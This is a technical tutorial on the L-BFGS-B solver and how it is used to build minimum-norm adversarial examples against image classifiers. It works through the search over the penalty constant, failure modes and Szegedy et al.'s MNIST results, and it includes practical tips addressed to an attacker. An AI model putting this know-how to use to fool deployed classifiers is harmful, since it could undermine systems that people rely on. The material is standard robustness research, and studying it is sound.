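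For the 221 by 221 photograph, 15 pairs take up 35 MB instead of 172 GB. The code also needs other arrays. CP2K, a molecular simulation program that includes a copy of the solver, gives the total workspace as 2mn + 11m² + 5n + 8m numbers, which is 41 MB here.

L-BFGS-B has to multiply B by vectors many times, and the compact form makes this cheap:

B = θI − WMWᵀ

W is an n by 2m matrix, W = [Y θS], whose columns are the stored y vectors followed by the stored s vectors multiplied by θ. M is a small 2m by 2m matrix built from dot products between them:

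M = [ −D Lᵀ ; L θSᵀS ]⁻¹

D is the diagonal matrix of the products s_i·y_i, and L contains the products s_i·y_j where s_i is newer than y_j. The semicolon separates the two rows of blocks. With one pair, L is zero and the compact form reduces to the BFGS update applied to θI.

To multiply B by a vector v, the solver computes Wᵀv, multiplies that by M and then by W, and subtracts the result from θv. With 15 pairs and 146,523 variables, this takes about 9 million multiplications, compared with 21 billion for a full matrix.

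This saving makes the approximation of f much cruder. The term WMWᵀ affects at most 2m directions, so 15 pairs can describe the curvature in at most 30 of 146,523 independent directions. B has the same curvature θ in every direction perpendicular to those.

### Why clipping a Newton step can fail

Attacks such as FGSM handle the box constraint by taking a step and clipping the result. Doing the same to a Newton or quasi-Newton step can increase f. Suppose that x = (1, 0.5), the gradient is (−3, 1), and the Hessian is

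H = [ 2 −2 ; −2 4 ]

The Newton step from (1, 0.5) is (2.5, 1), which leads to (3.5, 1.5). Clipping each coordinate to the range from 0 to 1 gives (1, 1). The first coordinate hasn't changed, and the second has increased by 0.5 even though its partial derivative is positive, so the quadratic f rises by 1.

The Newton step raised the second coordinate only because doing so would lower the function if the first coordinate also rose a lot. The bound prevents that large rise, so the second coordinate should go down to 0.25 instead. The solver therefore has to identify which coordinates will end up at a bound before it uses the curvature to move the others.

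### One iteration, step by step

At (0.9, 0.3), the example function has g = (−3, −4), and the bounds are 0 and 1. We assume the solver has no stored pairs yet and uses B = 10I, which matches the true curvature in the first coordinate but is only half of it in the second.

**The quadratic model.** The solver replaces f by

q(x) = f(x_k) + g·(x − x_k) + ½ (x − x_k)ᵀB(x − x_k)

where x_k is the current point. Evaluating q does not require running the network.

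**The projected path.** Starting from x_k, the solver follows the steepest-descent direction and holds each coordinate at its bound once it gets there:

x(t) = P(x_k − tg)

where P clips every coordinate to its bounds and t measures progress along the path. The path consists of straight segments and bends whenever a coordinate reaches a bound. In the example, the first coordinate has 0.1 left to go and moves at a rate of 3, so it reaches 1 at t = 0.033. The second has 0.7 to go at a rate of 4 and would reach 1 at t = 0.175.

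The **generalised Cauchy point** is the first local minimum of q along the path. The solver examines the segments in order. If d is the direction of travel along a segment and z is the displacement from x_k to the segment's start, then q has slope g·d + dᵀBz at the start and curvature dᵀBd. The minimum is therefore a distance of −slope/curvature in t from the start of the segment.

On the first segment, d = (3, 4), the slope is −25 and the curvature is 250. The minimum would be at t = 0.1, but the first coordinate reaches its bound at t = 0.033, so the path bends at (1, 0.433) and the solver continues along the second segment. On that segment, d = (0, 4), the slope is −10.67 and the curvature is 160. The minimum is 0.067 further along, at t = 0.1. The second coordinate has not yet reached its bound, so the search stops there, and the generalised Cauchy point is (1, 0.7).

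An image can have as many bends as it has pixel values. Recomputing the slope and curvature from scratch at each bend could take about n² operations in total, which would cancel the benefit of limited memory. Byrd and colleagues instead use the compact form to update them from one segment to the next. Only the first segment then needs work proportional to n, and each later one takes on the order of m² operations. A single iteration can therefore move thousands of pixels to their bounds or away from them.

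**Minimisation over the free variables.** The solver now fixes every coordinate that is at a bound at the Cauchy point and minimises q over the others, which are free. In the example, only the second coordinate is free, and its value of 0.7 already minimises q.

With more free variables, the curvature information helps most in this step. Suppose x = (0.5, 0.5), g = (−2, −4), and B is diagonal with entries 10 and 40. The Cauchy point is about (0.56, 0.62), which lowers q by 0.29. Both coordinates are free, and minimising over them gives (0.7, 0.6), which lowers q by 0.40.

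The 1995 method ignores the bounds on the free variables while it solves this problem. If the solution lies outside the box, the solver moves from the Cauchy point towards it and stops at the first bound it reaches. For example, if the Cauchy point is (0.2, 0.5) and the solution is (1.6, 0.9), it stops at (1, 0.73). With thousands of free pixels, a single pixel close to its bound can stop the move early for all of them.

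The 2011 version of the code clips the solution instead, which gives (1, 0.9) here. As the earlier example showed, clipping can lead uphill, so the code checks the slope and returns to the shortened move if that happens. LBFGS++, a separate C++ implementation, solves the problem exactly within the bounds.

**The line search.** The steps so far have used only the model, so the solver now has to check the proposed point against f itself. Let d be the vector from x_k to that point. Byrd and colleagues first try the full step and shorten it until it satisfies

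f(x_k + λd) ≤ f(x_k) + 0.0001 λ g·d

where λ is the fraction of the step taken. The condition asks for at least a ten-thousandth of the fall that the initial slope predicts. In the example, d = (0.1, 0.4) and g·d = −1.9. The value of f drops from 0.85 to 0.60, so the solver accepts the full step. The model had predicted a drop of 1.05, which is too optimistic because B underestimates the second curvature. Since both ends of the step lie in the box, every shorter step does too.

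The released Fortran code also tests whether the slope along the search direction d has flattened enough. If it has, s·y must be positive. But a step may hit a bound before the slope flattens, so the code still needs a rule for discarding (s, y) pairs.

**The new pair.** The gradient at (1, 0.7) is (−2, 4), so s = (0.1, 0.4) and y = (1, 8). From this pair, θ is 19.7, and the new approximation is

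B = [ 18.8 −2.2 ; −2.2 20.6 ]

Its estimate of the second curvature is now 20.6, close to the true value of 20.

In the second iteration, the gradient still pushes the first coordinate upwards, so it stays at its bound of 1. The second coordinate moves from 0.7 to 0.505, and f falls to 0.2003. The third iteration reaches the constrained minimum at (1, 0.5). A coordinate at a bound can leave it later, because every iteration computes a new path from the current gradient.

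### How much work an iteration takes

Byrd and colleagues found that the search for the Cauchy point takes about (2m + 2)n multiplications and divisions, where m is the number of pairs and n is the number of variables, plus the work of sorting the bends and examining the later segments. With 15 pairs and 146,523 variables, (2m + 2)n is about 4.7 million.

Byrd and colleagues tried three ways of minimising over the free variables. A direct method works on the free variables, a dual method works on the coordinates at their bounds, and a conjugate gradient method solves the same problem iteratively. If no coordinate is at a bound, the formulas give about 80 million operations for the direct method and 4.5 million for the dual method. The gap narrows as more coordinates reach their bounds, and Byrd and colleagues describe shortcuts for the direct method that they had not yet programmed. For a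 large network, the forward and backward passes take far more computation than any of these methods, so the running time depends mostly on how many times the solver evaluates f.

L-BFGS-B was tested on 18 variants of seven problems, with 44 to 2,000 variables and four stored pairs. The dual method was usually the fastest of the three methods. The number of variables was a poor guide to the number of iterations. Five versions of a problem with 2,000 variables took between 12 and 31 iterations, while one problem with 44 variables took about 1,000 or more.

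Byrd and colleagues also ran LANCELOT, a solver that uses the structure of f to build a more accurate approximation to the Hessian. L-BFGS-B tended to take less time per iteration but often needed more iterations. On one problem with 1,024 variables, the dual version of L-BFGS-B took 403 iterations and LANCELOT took 112. LANCELOT also identified sooner which coordinates belonged at their bounds. The two solvers suit different problems, and a neural network has little of the structure that LANCELOT uses. Byrd and colleagues chose the test problems partly because all the methods reached the same solution in every run, so the results provide little evidence about functions with many separate minima.

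### Which guarantees need smoothness or convexity

Every direction that the solver proposes leads downhill, at least at first. The Cauchy point has a lower value of q than x_k unless no movement within the box lowers f to first order, and the later minimisation can only reduce q further. The proposed step therefore satisfies

g·d + ½ dᵀBd < 0

Since B is positive definite, the second term is positive, so g·d must be negative. This argument, from the technical report, requires g to be the true gradient at x_k, but f does not have to be convex.

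If f is differentiable at x_k, a short enough step along d also passes the sufficient-decrease test. At a kink, the test can fail for every step length. For example, f(u, v) = 10|u| + v has no gradient at u = 0. Suppose the program returns (10, 1) as the gradient there. A step of −t(10, 1) then changes f by 100t − t = 99t, so f rises for every t > 0, although lowering v alone would reduce it. A ReLU network has a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. In a wide network, each switch usually changes the gradient only slightly, so one kink is unlikely to stop the solver, but proofs that assume a smooth function do not apply.

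A stronger result would show that the solver approaches a stationary point, where no small movement within the bounds lowers f to first order. The technical report contains no such theorem for L-BFGS-B. *LMBOPT* (2020) implements a different limited-memory method for problems with bounds, for which Neumaier and Azmi developed a general convergence theory. That theory requires f to have a continuous gradient. The classic proof for L-BFGS without bounds also requires f to be convex, with curvature between two positive limits. On a strictly convex quadratic, L-BFGS with exact line searches reaches the minimum in at most n steps, but this guarantee is of little use when n is 146,523.

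Even a proof of convergence to a stationary point would not by itself guarantee that the solver finds the lowest point in the box. If f is convex, every stationary point is a global minimum. If it isn't, the solver can stop at a local minimum or occasionally at a saddle point, and a different starting point may lead to a lower value. The loss of a deep network is generally not convex in the pixels, so the solver returns the best point it found from one starting point.

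### The settings and what they control

SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, provides the solver as a function called fmin_l_bfgs_b, with these defaults:

| Setting | Default | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| m | 10 | Number of stored correction pairs |
| factr | 10^7 | Relative fall in f below which the solver stops |
| pgtol | 10^−5 | Largest entry of the projected gradient at which it stops |
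| maxiter | 15,000 | Number of iterations |
| maxfun | 15,000 | Number of evaluations of f |
| maxls | 20 | Line-search steps per iteration |

More pairs give a better estimate of the curvature but require more memory and arithmetic. *Algorithm 778* (1997), the Fortran distribution on the Netlib software archive, recommends between 3 and 20 pairs. For the 146,523-value photograph, each extra pair takes 2.3 MB of memory.

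The first stopping test compares the fall in f over one iteration with the size of f:

(f_k − f_{k+1}) / max(|f_k|, |f_{k+1}|, 1) ≤ factr × machine precision

Machine precision in 64-bit arithmetic is about 2.2 × 10^−16, so the default factr stops the solver when the relative fall in the function's value is below 2.2 × 10^−9. The documentation suggests a factr of 10^12 for low accuracy and 10 for extremely high accuracy. In SciPy's minimize function, the user sets the threshold for the relative fall directly, as ftol.

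Because of the 1 in the denominator, the test compares the absolute decrease in f with the tolerance when f is small. Dividing f by a million therefore leaves the minimum in the same place but may make the solver stop much earlier. The default tolerance is also smaller than the changes in loss that most networks' arithmetic can represent. Near 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 10^−7 apart, so a loss computed in 32-bit arithmetic either changes by far more than the tolerance or does not change at all.

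The second test uses the projected gradient, P(x − g) − x, which measures how far each coordinate can still move downhill. At the constrained minimum (1, 0.5), the ordinary gradient of the example function is (−2, 0). Moving against it would only push the first coordinate past its bound, so the projected gradient is (0, 0) and the solver stops. Setting factr or pgtol to zero disables the corresponding test.

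A line search may evaluate f several times, so maxfun can end a run before maxiter does. If the user doesn't supply a gradient, SciPy can estimate it by changing one coordinate at a time. This takes more than 146,000 evaluations per gradient for the photograph.

The default step for the finite-difference estimate of the gradient is 10^−8. Adding that to a pixel of 0.5 in 32-bit arithmetic leaves the pixel at 0.5, so the estimated derivative is zero. If this happens for every pixel, the solver meets the projected-gradient test at the starting image and reports convergence without changing the image. An attacker with full access to the model should supply the gradient from the backward pass.

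SciPy returns a flag of 0 if one of the two tolerance tests stopped the run, 1 if the run reached the limit on iterations or evaluations, and 2 if it ended for another reason. An accompanying message gives that reason. The Fortran code labels a run "ABNO" if it ended abnormally without meeting either tolerance, and still returns the best point found. A flag of 0 means only that progress had slowed or that the projected gradient was small, and a run with a flag of 1 or 2 may still have found a useful point.

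### From the 1995 paper to the current SciPy code

The 1995 paper appeared in the *SIAM Journal on Scientific Computing*, and the Fortran 77 code followed in 1997 as Algorithm 778 of the *ACM Transactions on Mathematical Software*. The code uses "reverse communication", which means that whenever it needs new values of f and g, it returns control to the user's program, which computes them and calls the solver again. The solver can therefore work with any program that computes gradients, including later neural-network software.

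Morales and Nocedal revised the code in 2011. They changed the minimisation over free variables, which significantly improved performance according to the notes in CP2K's copy, and corrected an error in how the program estimated machine precision. The first stopping test multiplies factr by that estimate, so an error in it could change when a run stopped. Zhu, Byrd and colleagues list the revised code, version 3.0, as the current release on their *L-BFGS-B* software page.

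SciPy's solver is a modified translation of L-BFGS-B 3.0. SciPy replaced the Fortran code with C in version 1.15.0. Version 1.18.0 lets the solver use linear-algebra libraries with 64-bit integers. It also removed the iprint and disp options, which controlled printed output, from fmin_l_bfgs_b, so old attack scripts that pass either option to that function will now fail. SciPy describes version 1.18.1 as a bug-fix release.

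Two implementations of L-BFGS-B may therefore differ in how they minimise over the free variables, in their line search and in their default tolerances. On a function with many local minima, these differences can produce different answers from the same starting point. Anyone repeating a published attack should record the solver's version and all its settings.

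## Constructing an adversarial example with L-BFGS-B

L-BFGS-B minimises a function within bounds, but the search for an adversarial example has a further condition that the solver can't handle, which is that the label must change. Szegedy and colleagues write the perturbation as r and look for the smallest one that gives an image x a chosen label l:

minimise ‖r‖2, subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ x_i + r_i ≤ 1 for every pixel i

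Here f is the label that the classifier assigns, which has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore drop the condition on the label and add the loss for label l to the function that the solver minimises:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), subject to 0 ≤ x_i + r_i ≤ 1

This is a penalty method. The loss is high when the model gives label l a low probability, so the solver can lower the sum by changing the image to raise that probability, while the norm penalizes large changes. The constant c sets the balance between the loss and the norm. Nobody knows the right value of c in advance, so the attack searches for it.

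Szegedy and colleagues (2013) call their solver "box-constrained L-BFGS" and don't name an implementation. They most likely used L-BFGS-B, though the paper's wording doesn't confirm this. Tabacof and Valle (2016) named L-BFGS-B when they rebuilt the attack in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, and Carlini and Wagner describe it as the solver that earlier work used.

### A two-pixel classifier

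Suppose a classifier with two classes assigns the target label whenever the score

s = 3x_1 + 4x_2 − 6

is positive. At the image (0.5, 0.5) the score is −2.5. The weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the boundary is 2.5/5 = 0.5 away, and the nearest point on it is (0.8, 0.9). A good attack should return r = (0.3, 0.4).

The cross-entropy for the target label is log(1 + e^−s). With a constant C on the loss and a squared norm, the solver minimises

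‖r‖² + C·log(1 + e^−s)

The best r points along (3, 4), because moving sideways adds length without changing the score. If r has length a, the score is 5a − 2.5, and setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

2a = 5C / (1 + e^s)

The left side is the rate at which the length penalty grows as the perturbation gets longer, and the right side is the rate at which the weighted loss falls. For C = 0.3, the two sides are equal at a = 0.435, where the score is still −0.32 and the attack fails. For C = 0.6, they are equal at a = 0.588, where the attack succeeds but the perturbation is 18% longer than necessary. On the boundary, s = 0 and a = 0.5, which gives C = 0.4, so the attack fails for any smaller C and changes the image more than necessary for any larger C.

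### Which term the constant multiplies

Szegedy and colleagues multiply the norm by c but ask for the minimum c > 0 whose solution has the label l, and these two choices are inconsistent. Dividing their objective by c leaves the solution unchanged and puts a weight of 1/c on the loss, so a small c corresponds to a large C. With the squared norm, the two-pixel attack succeeds for every positive c below 2.5, so there is no smallest successful value. As c falls, the size of the perturbation matters less, and below about 0.8 the solver raises both pixels to 1, a change of length 0.71, the largest that the box allows from this image.

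A "minimum" C makes sense only if C multiplies the loss, since the smallest C that succeeds then gives the smallest perturbation, at least in this example. Tabacof and Valle write the objective this way, with C multiplying the cross-entropy, and seek the lowest C that still works.

Carlini and Wagner also multiply the norm by c when they restate the 2013 attack, but they look for the c that gives the closest adversarial example, which is correct whichever term c multiplies. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, repeats the problem by multiplying the norm by c and raising c until the attack succeeds. Taken literally, this moves the search the wrong way. In the example, c = 3 gives a perturbation of length 0.46, just short of the boundary, and doubling c to 6 shortens it to 0.30.

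A published constant is therefore hard to reuse unless the reader knows which term it multiplies, whether the norm is squared and how the program scales pixels. Changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies the squared norm by 65,025, so the threshold in the example rises from 0.4 to about 26,000.

### The search for C

Tabacof and Valle find C in two stages:

1. Start from a very small value ε. Double C and run L-BFGS-B, and repeat until the solution has the target label.
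2. Take 0 as the lower limit for C and the first successful value as the upper limit.
3. Run L-BFGS-B at the midpoint. After a success, keep the perturbation and make the midpoint the new upper limit. After a failure, make it the new lower limit.
4. Stop when the limits are less than ε apart, and return the last successful perturbation.

Zero is a safe lower limit because, with no weight on the loss, the best perturbation is none at all. Each run starts from an earlier run's solution (a "warm start"), which saves iterations because a small change in C usually moves the solution only slightly. The solver stores 15 correction pairs and runs for at most 150 iterations. Tabacof and Valle argue that a method using curvature is practical here because the variables are pixels rather than network weights. Their largest input has 146,523 values, while a network can have hundreds of millions of weights.

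In the two-pixel example, suppose the doubling has failed at 0.3 and succeeded at 0.6. The search continues like this:

| C | Length of r | Score | Target label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | −0.32 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.588 | 0.44 | Yes |
| 0.45 | 0.526 | 0.13 | Yes |
| 0.375 | 0.486 | −0.07 | No |
| 0.4125 | 0.507 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 0.394 | 0.496 | −0.02 | No |

C tends to 0.4 and the length to 0.5. The table leaves out one run, which repeats an earlier one. The published algorithm resets the lower limit to 0, so its first midpoint is half the successful value, and that is the value it tried just before, which failed. Using the last failure as the lower limit would avoid the repeat.

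If the first success comes after k doublings, the algorithm needs another k + 1 runs to bring the limits within ε of each other. With ε = 0.00001, the example takes 16 doublings to reach C = 0.655, then 17 bisections. At up to 150 iterations each, these 33 runs could take almost 5,000 iterations for one image and one target label. Six or seven bisections would be enough to bring the length within about 1% of the minimum, because near the threshold an error of 0.01 in C changes the length by only about 0.006.

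The doubling also needs an upper limit. If the offset in the score were −8 instead of −6, even the all-white image (1, 1) would score −1, so no valid image would have the target label and the loop would never end. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.lbfgs* (2019), a version of the attack for Huawei's machine learning framework, stops after 30 doublings. It returns the first success without bisecting. In the example with the squared norm, this would give a length of 0.606, 21% above the minimum.

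### Why the bounds belong in the solver

The box makes no difference so far because (0.8, 0.9) is a valid image. If the starting image is instead (0.9, 0.3) and the offset changes from −6 to −6.4, the score is again −2.5, and the best perturbation without bounds is again (0.3, 0.4). This leads to (1.2, 0.7). Clipping the first pixel to 1 lowers the score from 0 to −0.6, so the label doesn't change.

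A solver given the bounds stops the first pixel at 1 and moves the second further. It reaches the decision boundary at (1, 0.85), with r = (0.1, 0.55) and a length of 0.559. The threshold for C is now 0.55, so C = 0.4 leaves the score at −0.33. An attacker who searched for C without bounds and added them only for the final run would therefore fail.

With a linear score, the attacker can also ignore the bounds, clip every solution and keep raising C until the clipped image has the target label. This also gives (1, 0.85). In a network, though, the gradient changes from point to point, and an unbounded solver would follow the gradients at impossible images such as (1.2, 0.7).

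Carlini and Wagner considered clipping inside the loss, so that the network only receives valid pixels. They point out that a pixel far above its maximum then has a partial derivative of zero, so gradient descent doesn't lower it even when that might help. L-BFGS-B avoids this because it keeps every pixel within its bounds. Enforcing the bounds also seems to add little running time. According to the notes to Tabacof and Valle's code, the Fortran L-BFGS-B library is as fast as the unbounded L-BFGS in Torch7, the software that ran their networks.

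### Squared or plain norm

Szegedy and colleagues write |r| in the penalty form, which later authors have interpreted in different ways. Carlini and Wagner square the ℓ2 norm, as do Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) in *Foolbox*, a Python library of attacks. Tabacof and Valle leave it unsquared. The original problem has the same answer either way, because the perturbation with the smallest norm also has the smallest squared norm, but the choice can affect how the solver behaves.

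The plain norm has a kink at r = 0, where the first run starts. Its gradient, r/‖r‖, is 0/0 there. A program may return "not a number", which makes the run fail, or zero, which hides the kink. In the two-pixel example, a small first step towards the boundary raises the norm by 1 and lowers the loss by 4.62 per unit of length. For any C below 0.216, the norm outweighs the loss, so r = 0 is the true minimum. A program that returns zero for the norm's gradient still gives a downhill direction at this minimum. The line search then tries shorter and shorter steps, finds a higher value each time and fails.

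The failure is harmless here because such a small C could not have succeeded, but it looks the same as a failure that matters. The squared norm is the better choice for this solver because it has no kink and its gradient, 2r, is zero at the start.

The distance term can be something other than a norm of pixel changes. Wiyatno and colleagues count this flexibility as a main advantage of treating the attack as a general optimisation problem. For example, the stadv library uses SciPy's L-BFGS-B to optimise how far each pixel moves instead of how much its intensity changes.

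### Choosing the target label

The penalty form requires a target label, so finding the smallest change that produces any wrong label takes nine searches for a handwritten digit and 999 for an ImageNet photograph, each with its own doublings and bisections. Tabacof and Valle judged this too much computation for ImageNet and chose target labels at random. The resulting distances measure the change needed to reach a random label, so they are usually larger than the untargeted minimum.

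When the user doesn't specify a target label, Rauber and colleagues' program gets one from an attack that needs less computation. It steps along the gradient of the ordinary loss until the predicted label changes, then gives L-BFGS-B that wrong label as the target. This is a reasonable guess at a nearby class, but it isn't always the nearest. DeepFool's distance estimates, which divide each logit gap by its slope, could supply a short list of candidates using one gradient per class.

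The attacker also has to decide what counts as reaching the label. Foolbox lets users require a minimum probability as well as a changed prediction. If the two-pixel attack must give the target a probability of at least 0.6, the shortest perturbation grows from 0.5 to 0.581. Distances from evaluations with different success criteria are therefore not directly comparable.

### Choosing the loss

Cross-entropy keeps falling after the label has changed, so too large a C pushes the image well past the boundary. Carlini and Wagner preferred a loss that equals the largest other logit minus the target's logit until the image reaches the boundary, and zero beyond it. In the two-pixel example this loss is max(−s, 0), and the perturbation has length 2.5C, up to a maximum of 0.5. Every C from 0.2 upwards therefore gives the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary, so the search for C hardly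 matters.

But this loss has a kink on the boundary, where the solution lies. The gradient jumps there instead of shrinking smoothly to zero, which can make a quasi-Newton method's line search and curvature estimate unreliable. Carlini and Wagner mostly used the Adam optimiser, which has no line search. Because the solution lies on the boundary, the attacker also needs to perturb the input slightly further to change the label.

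Carlini and Wagner explain the weakness of cross-entropy differently. They report that its average gradient was about 2^−20 near the original image and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search would then be far too large later, and the solver would greedily lower the loss without limiting the distance. This would be a serious problem for a loss built directly on the target's probability, which barely changes while it is near zero, but it does not describe the targeted cross-entropy above, whose gradient is largest at the original image, at 4.62, and falls to 2.5 on the boundary. Their printed formula for the cross-entropy objective also has the opposite sign from the one an attacker would minimise, so it is hard to tell which function produced those gradients.

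### When the search gives the true minimum

Suppose that for some C the solver finds the global minimum of the penalised objective, at r_C. Then r_C is the shortest perturbation with a loss as low as its own, because any shorter one would give a lower objective. This holds whatever the shape of the loss function.

In a two-class model, the label changes exactly when the cross-entropy falls below log 2, about 0.69, so the attacker needs the C whose solution has that loss. If the loss is convex in the pixels, adding the squared norm gives the objective a single minimum that moves continuously as C changes. The attacker can then bisect on C to bring the loss as close to 0.69 as they like.

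Without convexity, the solution can jump over the boundary as C changes. An easy way to see this is to keep the two-pixel classifier but use the loss that FGSM uses, the cross-entropy of the original class, with a minus sign because the attacker wants to raise it:

‖r‖² − C·log(1 + e^s)

The set of adversarial examples is the same as before. Starting from the original image, the solver stops at length 0.20 when C = 0.44, but continues to (1, 1), at length 0.71, when C = 0.46. No value of C makes it stop at length 0.5. The objective's slope is zero there when C = 0.4, but the point is a maximum along the line to the boundary. Bisection would therefore return a perturbation about 40% too long, however precisely it determined C. MindSpore uses this negative cross-entropy for untargeted attacks, but with a plain norm.

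Tabacof and Valle show that the untargeted problem is non-convex even for a linear model. With linear logits, the inputs assigned to each wrong class form a convex region, but the attacker may enter any of these regions, and together they surround the region of the correct class. Two nearby adversarial examples can therefore lie on opposite sides of an image that the model still classifies correctly. Fixing a target label removes this non-convexity for linear logits, but deep networks are non-convex for other reasons.

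Szegedy and colleagues state that their method would be exact for convex losses. This is true of cross-entropy with two classes, but it can be false with more, because the label no longer changes at one fixed level of the loss. Suppose the example has a third class, and the target's logit exceeds that class's by 4x_1 − 3x_2. At (0.8, 0.9) this lead is 0.5, so (0.3, 0.4) is still the shortest perturbation that works. But the cross-entropy also falls as the lead over the third class grows, which changes the direction of the solution. Although the loss is convex, bisection therefore converges to r = (0.42, 0.31), whose length of 0.521 is only 4% above the minimum. This excess shrinks when the third class has a low probability.

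Foolbox includes an attack that needs no search over the constant. It uses SLSQP, a solver that accepts nonlinear constraints, to minimise the squared norm while holding the target's loss at a chosen value. That value is log 2 when there are two classes, because both have probability 0.5 at the decision boundary. With ten classes, the target's probability at the boundary can be anywhere from just above 0.1 to 0.5, so the loss there ranges from 0.69 to 2.30 and the attacker has to guess which value to use. SLSQP also stores a full curvature matrix, which L-BFGS-B was designed to avoid.

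For deep networks, choosing the smallest successful constant is a heuristic, though apparently a good one. Carlini and Wagner tested it with their own loss and found that the resulting distance was within 5% of the distance from the best constant 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time. Since a larger constant occasionally gives a shorter perturbation, an attacker should keep the shortest successful perturbation from all the runs. Tabacof and Valle's algorithm instead returns the perturbation from the smallest successful C. Warm starts can also affect the result when the loss is non-convex, because a run that begins near an earlier solution may settle in the same local minimum. A few runs from random points near the original image would test for this.

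### Runs that stop too early

Bisection relies on every run reaching its minimum. If a run stops early and misses the target label, the algorithm raises the lower limit and never tries a smaller C again. Stopping early can also produce a false success. At C = 0.3 in the two-pixel example, L-BFGS-B has no correction pairs yet and starts with a curvature estimate of 1, which is too low. Its first step goes to (1, 1), which has the target label, and only later iterations bring it back to the minimum at 0.435, which does not. A run cut off after one iteration would therefore count as a success, the upper limit would drop to 0.3, and the search would never reach 0.4.

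If the solver's exit flag shows that a run reached its limit on iterations or evaluations, the attacker should extend the run before trusting the result. Recording every point where the program evaluates the network also helps, because an intermediate point is sometimes an adversarial example with a smaller perturbation than the one returned. Checking the label at each point takes no extra forward pass, since the logits are already available.

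The most misleading early stop happens when the loss is so flat that its gradient rounds to zero, because the original image then passes the projected-gradient test for convergence. Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS stopped this way on defensively distilled networks and worked again once they used their logit-based loss.

Doubling C does not help when the gradient is zero, because their product is still zero. A perturbation of exactly zero at every C is the sign of this problem. With the squared norm and a working gradient, the optimizer should usually change the image a little, even when C is too small to change the label.

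### Line searches that fail

A run can also end because the line search finds no acceptable step within its limit of attempts. The kinks in a ReLU network rarely cause this while the solver is making large gains, but near the minimum the remaining gains are tiny and a kink can hide them completely. The attacker can discard the stored pairs, restart from the best point, and compare the new objective with the old one. If the two are nearly equal, the line search probably failed too late to affect the result much.

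Randomness in the model causes a more serious failure. If the defender resizes each image at random, or the attacker forgets to switch off dropout (the random removal of units during training), two evaluations of the same image give different losses. Shortening the step shrinks the expected improvement but not the noise, so the line search ends up comparing noise. The noise also distorts the curvature estimate. If it changes an entry of the gradient by 0.1 over a step of 0.01, the estimate is off by 10.

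The attacker can test for randomness by evaluating the original image twice. If the results differ, the attacker usually fixes the random draws for the whole run, or averages the loss and gradient over the same set of draws each time. This gives the solver a deterministic function to minimise, but the resulting image may fool the model only under those draws, so the attacker should check its label under new ones.

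A wrong gradient produces the same symptom. MindSpore's 2019 code gives the solver the plain norm plus C times the cross-entropy as the objective, but returns the gradient of the cross-entropy without C or the norm. Its first run uses C = 0.00002. In the two-pixel example, moving a short distance towards the boundary would then raise the objective by almost that distance, while the returned gradient predicts a fall 4.62 times as large. The line search would fail at the original image for every C up to 0.16. From C = 0.33 onwards the solver could move, but it would still move towards a point where the cross-entropy is flat instead of the minimum of the objective. The program may well find adversarial examples this way, but the lengths of their perturbations are poor estimates of the minimum. Changing a few pixels slightly and comparing the change in the objective with the gradient's prediction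 would reveal the mismatch.

### Losses from 32-bit and 8-bit numbers

Many attack programs, including the CleverHans library by default, compute in 32-bit arithmetic. Near the solution of the two-pixel example, the objective is about 0.53, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.00000006 apart. The objective is almost flat there, so moving r by less than about 0.00016 doesn't change the computed value. This is precise enough for most purposes.

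Large constants cause larger rounding errors. With C = 10,000 and a loss of 0.7, the objective is 7,000, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0005 apart. Smaller changes in the squared norm are lost when the program adds the two terms, so the solver stops shortening the perturbation. The program can prevent this by converting the loss to 64 bits before multiplying it by C and adding the norm. MindSpore's code instead converts the sum back to the precision of the input, which is often 32 bits.

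Saving the image is the last step that loses precision. L-BFGS-B treats pixels as continuous, but an 8-bit image allows only 256 levels. The image (0.8055, 0.896) has a score of 0.0005, so it just reaches the target label. Rounding its pixels to levels 205 and 228 lowers the score to −0.012, and raising the second pixel by one level brings it back to 0.004. Carlini and Wagner similarly repair rounded images by changing one pixel value at a time until the attack works again, and they report that this never failed for their attacks.

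Rounding matters more for a minimum-norm attack than for FGSM with a step of 0.1, because the changes are much smaller. If no value in an 8-bit image changes by as much as half a level, rounding restores the original exactly. For a photograph with 146,523 values, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.7 could vanish if it were spread evenly. An attacker should therefore check the saved image's label and measure its distance from the original.

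Even this check can give different answers on different runs when the image lies very close to the boundary. According to Foolbox's release notes on PyUp, a site that tracks Python packages, an otherwise deterministic model can behave randomly there because operations such as summing many numbers may round differently each time. Requiring a small positive margin for the target label makes the result repeatable but makes the perturbation slightly larger.

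## What the L-BFGS-B experiments found

Szegedy and colleagues report that their 2013 attack found an adversarial example close to the original, and hard to tell from it by eye, for every image on every network they tried. The networks included AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and several classifiers for MNIST digits. They also attacked a car detector built on features that a network of about a billion parameters had learned from unlabelled YouTube images.

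### How small the perturbations were

For MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues trained six classifiers. Three were linear and differed only in weight decay, a penalty λ on large weights. Two had two hidden layers of sigmoid units. The sixth used features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its own input. The attack perturbed the training images until a classifier got all of them wrong. They measured each perturbation by its root mean square (RMS), the typical change per pixel:

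√(Σ (x′_i − x_i)² / n)

An MNIST image has n = 784 pixels, so multiplying the RMS by √784 = 28 gives the ℓ2 norm.

| Classifier | Test error | Average RMS | Average ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 10^−4 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, λ = 10^−2 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Sigmoid, two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Sigmoid, two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
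| Autoencoder features, 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

Strong weight decay more than doubled the distance for the linear classifiers but nearly tripled their test error. The sigmoid networks were far more accurate than the first linear classifier and about equally easy to fool. All these distances are upper bounds, and DeepFool's shorter perturbations on another MNIST network suggest they are not tight.

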